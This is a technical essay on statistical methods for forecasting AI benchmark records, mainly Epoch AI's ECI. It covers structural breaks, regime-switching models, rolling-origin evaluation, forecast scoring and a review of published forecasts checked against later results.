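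### Methods that don't need a break date

Several methods adapt to a change without first estimating when it happened. The table shows the results of applying them to the same 17 records, with explanations below.

| Method | Drift (points a year) | Forecast for April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, one-year half-life | 14.3 | 175.6 |
| Average over nine windows | 15.1 | 176.4 |
| Straight line | 13.4 | 172.4 |
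| Straight line with intercept correction | 13.4 | 174.7 |
| Latest increment continued | 25.2 | 186.5 |

Discounting keeps all the data but gives older increments less weight. If wᵢ is the weight of an increment dᵢ over a gap of Δᵢ years, then

drift = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢΔᵢ

In the table, each gap's weight halves for every year of age, measured from the middle of the gap. The wait after GPT-4 takes up 31% of the period but gets 12% of the weight. The resulting drift estimate is about as precise as an ordinary average over 2.3 years. The forecaster has to choose the half-life, and using six months instead of a year would raise the drift to 16.0. Trying several half-lives and keeping the one that fits best carries the same danger of false alarms as searching for a break date.

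Averaging over windows means fitting the drift from many starting points and averaging the forecasts. Nine of the ECI records are followed by at least a year of data, and the drifts fitted from them range from 11.4 to 17.0. Only one of the nine windows includes the year after GPT-4, so that year has little influence on the average. Pesaran and Timmermann also tried weighting each window by its past accuracy, measured on the last quarter of each series, which they set aside for this purpose. For the ECI, that quarter would be four increments, too few to rank nine windows.

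The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry popularised two other remedies, intercept correction and differencing. Both are designed for forecasts that keep missing in the same direction after a shift. Intercept correction adds the latest residual to every future forecast. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.3 points above the straight line, so the corrected forecast is 2.3 points higher. If the level has shifted, this moves the forecast to the new level immediately. If GPT-5.5 Pro's score was high by chance, the correction carries that error into every future forecast. Averaging the last three residuals reduces that risk, and would add only 0.9 points here.

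Differencing achieves something similar by removing the level from the equation. A level shift then affects only one increment, which is why a random walk with drift needs no intercept correction. Differencing once doesn't protect against a change in the drift. To handle that, the forecaster can difference a second time, which assumes that the series will keep rising at its latest rate.

Extrapolating from the latest increment can work surprisingly well just after a break in a long economic series, but AI records are too irregular for it. GPT-5.5 Pro added 3.4 points in 49 days, which extrapolates to 25 points a year. The same method would have given 36 points a year after o3 and 3 after GPT-5 Pro. Discounting older data and averaging over windows suit the ECI better because they respond to a change without relying on a single increment.

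### Regimes and breaks still to come

All these methods react to changes that have already happened. A regime-switching model also allows for future changes. It assumes that the series moves between a few states, each with its own drift, and has a fixed chance of switching in each period.

Suppose the ECI has a slow regime of 8 points a year and a fast one of 15, with a 5% chance of a switch each quarter. After each quarter, the forecaster updates the probability of each regime by Bayes' rule. If the fast regime has a probability of 90% and the index then rises by only 2 points in a quarter, that probability falls only to about 85%, because a rise that small is common in the fast regime too.

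The forecast averages over the regimes. If the series is certainly in the fast regime now, the expected rise over the next four quarters is 14.5 points, compared with 15 if that regime were sure to last. Further ahead, the expected pace falls towards 11.5 points a year, the midpoint between the two regimes. This slowdown follows from assuming that the old slow regime can return. The model also rules out a regime faster than any in the data, such as one in which AI systems do most of the research.

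Other models draw new parameters at each break. *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) describes two versions. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann draw the new parameters from a distribution based on all past regimes, so the next regime is as likely to resemble an old one as the current one. Koop and Potter centre the distribution on the latest regime. For the ECI, the first version makes the next break more likely to be a slowdown than a speed-up, because the earlier regime was slower. The second version makes the two equally likely.

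Both versions need some link between regimes. If a break made all earlier data irrelevant, the forecaster would have only their prior assumptions about the new drift, and the forecasts could be absurd.

It is hard to choose among these models by how well they fit past data. In *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, Goulet Coulombe (2019) notes that economists have described changes in US interest-rate policy as switching regimes, as a single break and as gradual drift. He adds that "methods often detect what they are designed to detect", and that many fit the past well but struggle to beat a simple benchmark model on new data. He prefers to look first for an observable variable that explains the change, and treats an unexplained shift over time as close to a last resort. For AI, that variable might be the amount of compute laboratories use for reinforcement learning, if they published it.

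### A test on sixty economic series

Bauwens and colleagues compared break models with simpler ones on 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011, including output, prices, interest rates and unemployment. They fitted each model to data through 1979 and made a forecast, then repeatedly added one observation, refitted and forecast again until the data ran out. They forecast the quarterly series one quarter and one year ahead, and the monthly series one month and one year ahead.

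The simpler models were mostly autoregressions fitted to a rolling window of fixed length or to all the data so far. The break models included the two kinds described above and models whose coefficients changed in every period or at random times. The table shows how often the single best model for a series was a break model.

| Series and horizon | Best point forecast came from a break model | Best predictive likelihood came from a break model |
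|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, one quarter ahead | 85% | about 20% |
| Quarterly, one year ahead | 77% | about 20% |
| Monthly, one month ahead | 67% | 5% |
| Monthly, one year ahead | 67% | 0% |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two measures. The point forecast is only the central value. Predictive likelihood is the probability density the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it also penalises a range that is too wide or too narrow. Bauwens and colleagues conclude that the two groups' point forecasts were about equally accurate, and that at least part of the difference in likelihood came from the width of their ranges.

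The advantage in point forecasts was also small. For the quarterly series, the best break model's typical error was 1.3% lower than the best simple model's one quarter ahead, and 1.9% lower one year ahead. The average differences in error and in likelihood were not statistically significant. The comparison uses the model from each group that turned out to be best, which a forecaster can't identify in advance.

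No method was consistently best, and the results were broadly similar after 2007, a period that includes the financial crisis. Bauwens and colleagues recommend building a model for the series at hand instead of applying one automatic procedure to every series. For the quarterly series, a simple autoregression with a five-year window had the best likelihood more often than any other model. That window holds 20 observations, about as many as the ECI has records. This is somewhat reassuring for a forecaster who can't fit a more complicated model, though economic growth rates behave quite differently from a record that never falls.

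### Allowing for the next break in the ECI

A forecaster with one break in the data can't estimate a full model of future breaks, but can add a simple allowance for one. Starting from the forecast of 177.8 and its standard deviation of 4.6, the forecaster can assume a 25% chance that the drift changes by 8 points a year halfway through the forecast period, with a rise and a fall equally likely. A change of this size is about half the current drift and close to the change that Epoch AI estimated for 2024.

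A change of 8 points a year that lasts half a year moves the final score by 4 points. The average forecast stays at 177.8 because the two directions cancel. The variance increases by 0.25 × 4² = 4, so the standard deviation becomes

√(4.6² + 4) ≈ 5.0

Even this small allowance grows quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead. If the chance is the same 25% every year, the results are as follows.

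| Forecast for April | Central forecast | Standard deviation without new breaks | With new breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 177.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 2028 | 194.4 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 2029 | 210.9 | 10.2 | 15.6 |

The variance from new breaks grows roughly with the cube of the number of years forecast, faster than the variance from ordinary innovations or from error in the estimated drift. This is because a longer forecast can include more breaks, and early breaks have more time to move the series away from its predicted path. By 2029, new breaks account for more than half of the total variance.

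The 25% is an assumption, and different ways of estimating it give different results. One way is to count past breaks in the series. If every yearly break probability from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely before seeing the data, then k breaks in n years imply a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the next year. One break in the three years of ECI records gives 40%, or 20% if the 2024 break was a false alarm. METR's time horizons, with one apparent break in about seven years, give 22%.

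Economic data suggest a lower rate of breaks. Bauwens and colleagues found no more than three breaks in any quarterly series over almost 53 years, or less than 6% a year. That rate may be too low for AI benchmarks, because AI research changes faster than a national economy and because their models may have missed small or short-lived breaks. Forecasters can also draw on experts, who may know about a new training method before it affects any benchmark score but may also have a reason to exaggerate what it can do.

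The disagreement hardly matters for a one-year forecast, because any probability between 6% and 40% gives a standard deviation between 4.7 and 5.2. For a three-year forecast, the same probabilities give standard deviations from 11.8 to 18.1, so a forecaster should state the assumed probability along with the result.

### When to override the trend

A forecaster who knows about a specific event, such as a pause in training at a large laboratory or a shortage of chips, may have reason to override the trend, because past scores contain no information about the event. If compute growth halves, a drift estimated while compute was growing fast will be too high, as the earlier compute scenarios showed. *METR time horizons now 10x year* overrides the trend in this way when it predicts a slowdown.

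Before a trend levels off, good evidence of its ceiling has to come from outside the series. METR notes that when an S-shaped curve is fitted only to early data, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

There are also good reasons not to adjust the trend for news. The drift estimated from past data already includes the effects of delays, failed training runs and scarce chips, so a new shortage justifies a lower forecast only if it is more severe than the usual ones. Known events are also a biased sample, because laboratories announce pauses but rarely announce breakthroughs a year ahead. A forecaster who adjusts for every piece of news will therefore tend to forecast too little progress.

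A pause at one company may also have little effect on the record. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best model from any other company was almost 6 points behind in Epoch AI's September scores, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it 47 days later, so the record would have stood still no longer than that even if OpenAI had stopped releasing models after GPT-5.5 Pro.

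It helps to turn the event into numbers before changing the forecast. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a pause that halves the ECI's drift for three months. The expected loss is

0.4 × 0.25 × 8.3 ≈ 0.8 points

which is small next to a standard deviation of 4.6. A pause like this isn't worth an override in a one-year forecast. A chip limit that halves the drift for three years would lower the 2029 forecast by about 25 points, and ignoring good evidence of one would be a serious mistake.

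The limits of the test should always override the trend. A forecast of 93 hours might have been right about AI models and still been impossible to check on the task suite METR was using in May 2026, which was unreliable above 16 hours.

For all other events, the forecaster should save both the unadjusted and adjusted forecasts, with the date and reason for the change, so that anyone can later check whether the adjustment made the forecast more accurate.

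## Checking the forecasts against later results

A forecaster can test a method before the forecast date arrives by applying it to past data. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the model using only the data available then, and compares its forecasts with the later results. Repeating this from a series of past dates, and refitting the model each time, is called rolling-origin evaluation. The origin is the date on which a forecast starts.

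### Replaying the record ECI

As a small example, a forecaster fits a model to the six quarter-end values of the record ECI up to June 2024 and predicts the record for December 2024. The forecaster then adds the September value, refits the model and predicts March 2025. Repeating this until the data end in June 2026 gives seven forecasts, each six months ahead.

An average error of 3 points means little by itself, so the forecaster compares each method with simple baselines, usually the last value (which assumes the record doesn't change), a random walk with drift, and a straight line. The table gives the average absolute error in ECI points.

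| Method | All seven forecasts | Without the first |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Random walk, drift from all data | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Random walk, drift from the latest year | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Straight line | 5.9 | 4.7 |

All four methods missed the rise at the end of 2024. None predicted more than about 132 for December, when the record reached 142.7. After that, the random walk with drift estimated from all the data had less than half the error of the straight line, because it starts from the latest record while the line was still catching up with the jump. Estimating the drift from the latest year alone did not help. Those forecasts adapted quickly to the faster pace but then overshot three times in a row, because the one-year window contained the jumps to o1-mini and o1.

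### Scoring the range

A 95% range should contain the outcome about 95% of the time. The ranges for the random walk with all the data contained six of the seven outcomes, or 86%, and missed only December 2024. This is compatible with good ranges, because seven independent forecasts with perfect 95% ranges would include at least one miss 30% of the time.

Coverage is also easy to achieve with ranges so wide that they are useless. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalises both a forecast in the wrong place and a range of the wrong width:

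CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ · average of |X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast distribution. The score is in the same units as the series, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error. The table shows the scores for three normal forecast distributions, all centred on 165.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | CRPS if the outcome is 166 | CRPS if the outcome is 171 |
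|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 points | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 9 points | 2.1 | 3.6 |

The narrow forecast scores best when the outcome is close to its center and worst when it is far away. CRPS is a proper score, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence will sometimes score better on one forecast, but should expect a worse average.

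### Comparing two methods

The random walk beat the straight line by 2.6 points on average, but seven forecasts might produce such a gap by chance. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for this in 1995. The forecaster calculates d, the difference between the two methods' errors, for each forecast, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = (average d) / √( (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γ₍h−1₎) / n )

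Here n is the number of forecasts, h is how many steps ahead they reach, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γ₁ is the covariance between neighbouring values of d.

The covariances are necessary because the forecasts overlap. The forecasts from June and September 2024 both cover the last quarter of 2024, when the record rose by 6.2 points, so both missed that rise. If the innovations are independent and the forecaster knows the drift, the errors of two h-step-ahead forecasts made k steps apart have a correlation of (h − k)/h. The correlation is 0.5 for consecutive half-year forecasts made each quarter, and 0.92 for consecutive year-ahead forecasts made each month. Making forecasts more often therefore adds little evidence. The seven ECI forecasts cover two years, or only four separate half-years.

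In small samples the test finds differences too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies the statistic by

√( (n + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/n) / n )

and takes the cut-off from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the random walk and the straight line, the uncorrected statistic is 3.0, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. The correction lowers it to 2.35 and raises the cut-off to 2.45, so the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level.

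### Checking the residuals

A forecaster can also test a model without making any forecasts, by looking for patterns in its residuals. If the model has captured everything predictable, residuals at different dates should be uncorrelated. The Ljung-Box test combines the correlations at several lags into one statistic:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r(k)² / (n − k)

where r(k) is the correlation between residuals k steps apart and n is the number of residuals. The 16 surprises in the random-walk example have correlations of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.11 at the first three lags. This gives a Q of about 0.6, far below the 5% cut-off of 7.8, so the model passes easily.

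With 16 residuals, though, a model can pass even when it has a serious fault. If the test covers only the first lag, the model fails only when the correlation exceeds 0.45. The older technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data had a correlation of 0.45, and if AI records had the same correlation, the test would miss it about half the time. A test of three lags is even less sensitive, because the first correlation has to reach 0.64 for the model to fail if the other two are zero.

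### Using the edition available at the time

The seven-forecast example gives every method an unfair advantage because it uses ECI scores published in 2026, although the first forecast starts in June 2024. The index could not have existed in its present form then, because GPT-5, one of the two AI models that fix its scale, came out in August 2025. A fair test would use only the scores available when each forecast starts.

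Revisions to the scores can be as large as the differences between methods. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's edition with data to December 2025 and 153.1 in the September 2026 edition. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken the record with 161 points, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5 is 0.3 points short of the record in the edition used for the random-walk example, but holds it again in the September edition. A forecast of a new record by the end of June would therefore be right or wrong depending on the edition.

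Epoch AI also changes its scoring rules. According to Aigazine, an earlier update replaced separate scores for different settings of the same AI model with the model's best result across all of them. The latest revision may have changed the early scores the most. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives GPT-4 a score of 122 in November 2026, compared with about 126 in earlier editions. With GPT-4 at 122 and GPT-5.5 Pro unchanged, the full-sample drift would be 12.6 points a year instead of 11.4, so a new edition can change the forecast as well as the result it is checked against.

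One solution is to forecast the gain over a named AI model instead of the score. To check the forecast, the forecaster takes both scores from the same edition. This cancels out revisions that shift every score by the same amount, but not revisions that stretch the scale.

### Eight curves compared

In April 2026, Epoch AI used a rolling-origin test to check whether AI progress had sped up. The analysts compared eight curves on four measures. Two were the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The others were an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML V2, in which AI models write code for unusual machine learning problems.

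| Curve | Equation for the score at time t |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one straight line for reasoning models and one for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | a straight line, or two segments if BIC favours a break |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

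The hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at the date t₀. Because time horizons are already in logarithms, the exponential curve means their doubling time keeps shrinking.

The first fits used data up to June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. After each fit, the analysts measured forecast errors on the next observation and on all observations within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose six months as the main horizon in advance. The six-month error covers all observations within that period, so it includes many forecasts that reach only a few weeks ahead.

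The analysts tested how stable the rankings were by removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series. They counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. They also repeated the comparison with record-setting models, with named releases and with two kinds of daily series, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

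Three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the growth rate can't be estimated precisely. This matters for long forecasts because a line with a steeper slope and a hyperbolic curve can fit two years of data about equally well but later give very different predictions.

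A straight line fitted WeirdML best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives AI models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily miss a break. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

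The reasoning split also succeeded partly because of hindsight. The expanding windows keep later scores out of each fit, but the analysts chose the eight curves in 2026. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first ones that September. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the speed-up with these methods. The ECI test period also contains fewer than four separate half-years.

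### Fixed models on newer questions

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) compared forecasting methods using far more data. They ran 19 open-source AI models on 12 datasets of dated questions about material such as patents, court decisions and medical abstracts. They then grouped each model's scores by question date and forecast its score on the next year's or month's questions.

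The methods included ARIMA models chosen by AICc and simple exponential smoothing, which averages past scores with less weight on older ones. Damped Holt adds a trend that gradually flattens. Chronos-2 is a neural network trained on many other time series, so the forecaster doesn't need to fit it to each new series. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points. LiveCodeBench is a separate test on dated programming problems, with 28 models.

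| Method | Yearly, 12 datasets | Monthly, same collection | Monthly, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped Holt | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Last value | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Two of the 12 datasets lacked usable monthly dates, so the monthly column covers ten. Chronos-2 had the lowest error in the first two columns, but in the yearly test it beat the last-value forecast by only 0.06 points. On LiveCodeBench, the last-value forecast was best, and ARIMA beat only the plain average. ARIMA beat the last-value forecast in the main monthly test, where single months are noisy and averaging several helps.

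These results do not carry over directly to frontier forecasts, because the AI models in the study never change. Their scores change because the questions do, and can rise or fall. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on newer questions in a news quiz but worse on newer papers in a citation test. A frontier series rises as developers release better models, so a forecast that repeats its last value is almost always too low. This baseline was close to the best method in the study's yearly test, but it had the largest error of any method on the record ECI.

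Thomas and colleagues also found that a smaller average error doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the monthly test, forecasting with the last value gave 20% less error than forecasting with the average of all past scores, but it was worse at picking which AI model would do best next. Much of its advantage came from smaller errors of the kind all the models shared, such as those caused by an unusually hard month, which don't affect the models' ranking. Without those shared errors, its advantage fell to 3%.

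### Forecasts made in February 2025

Few people have published numerical benchmark forecasts early enough for others to check them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did so in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, after testing six methods on past data. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. This measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models.

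They sorted 38 AI models by release date into four equal groups, then fitted each method to the earlier groups to predict the next one. The table shows the typical error for frontier models on six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

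For frontier models, compute predicted scores slightly better than release date in the direct method, but release date did better in both two-step methods, including the best method overall. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores directly for all models, not just frontier ones, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. A release date can't distinguish small AI models from large ones, but at the frontier it may reflect improvements in algorithms that compute figures leave out.

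The test included few frontier models, and some of its windows covered only two months, so it offers little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The method that predicts Elo from date and then score from Elo came second, but Pimpale and colleagues chose it because Elo ratings were available for nearly all frontier models. They made one set of forecasts for a simple agent, meaning an AI model with a few basic tools, and another for the best publicly reported agents.

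| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Best results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | nearly 80% in late 2025 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | between 66% and 93% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, expert = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast | no comparable score found |

The SWE-bench result comes from *The November Revolution* by Zero Shot Press, and CodingFleet's list of successive Claude records includes a score of 80.9%. The forecast of 87% was therefore about 6 or 7 points too high, but it was still much closer than the last-value baseline, which assumes no progress. The best public agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62% when Pimpale and colleagues wrote, so that baseline would have been about 18 points too low.

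Using data from Stanford's AI Index, Globaia gives a single range for four agent benchmarks, with no separate score for Cybench. Depending on where Cybench falls in that range, the forecast of 66% was either about right or too low. Checking the simple-agent forecasts would require running newer AI models with the same simple agent, since results from more elaborate agents are not comparable.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The forecast concerned the best publicly reported scores, so the scores developers report are the better match. By that measure the forecast was close, since CodingFleet's review of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, lists a developer-reported record of 93.9%. The best score in Epoch AI's own data was only 83% in November 2026,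 according to Globaia, probably in part because developers tune the software around their AI models for the test.

The researchers had expected their forecasts to be too low because most of their data predated reasoning models. But their January forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

### The ECI forecasts in September and November 2026

The two random-walk forecasts that start from GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 also give a value for every date before April 2027. For 3 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the full-sample drift of 11.4 points a year implied a record of 165.4, and the drift since April 2024 of 16.5 points a year implied 167.3. Lee gives Astra a score of 166.

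| Forecast | Central value | 95% range | Error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 165.4 | 158.9 to 172.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Since April 2024 | 167.3 | 161.9 to 172.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The full-sample forecast was slightly closer, but a score of 167 would have favored the other forecast. Scores often differ by a point between editions. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points, compared with 161.1 in Epoch AI's data from 2 September, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by 0.4 points after the edition used for the forecast. Measurement error is larger still, as the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, more than three times the gap between the two forecasts.

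Perfect measurement wouldn't have settled the question either. Suppose the faster drift is exactly right and the volatility is 3.8 points per root year. Ordinary random shocks would then typically move the September record by 2.3 points, and the forecast with the slower drift would still come closer about a third of the time. The forecaster would need about 24 separate checks of this length, taking almost nine years, for the two forecasts' average squared errors to differ by two standard errors. Longer forecasts separate the two drifts more clearly, but fewer fit into the same period, so the total time hardly changes.

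The scoring date matters too, because the record moves in jumps. Claude Fable 5.2 set the newest record, 174, on 9 November 2026. For the November rows in this table, we subtract one point from Epoch AI's new scores because we assume its new method raised them by about the average amount.

| Scoring date in 2026 | Record | Full-sample forecast | Forecast since April 2024 | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
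| 2 September | 164 | 165.4 | 167.3 | full sample |
| 3 September | 166 | 165.4 | 167.3 | full sample |
| 8 November | 168 | 167.5 | 170.3 | full sample |
| 9 November | 173 | 167.5 | 170.4 | since April 2024 |

A single release changed which forecast scored better overnight. Scoring forecasts only on days with a new record tends to favour the faster drift, and scoring them just before a release favours the slower one. To avoid this, the forecaster should choose the scoring dates in advance, such as the last day of each quarter.

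The two forecasts for the record on 31 December 2026 are 169.2 and 172.7. The record can't fall unless Epoch AI revises the scores, so on the adjusted scale it will be at least 173 and both forecasts will be too low. The higher forecast could still miss by less than a point, and even the lower one's 95% range extends to about 178.6.
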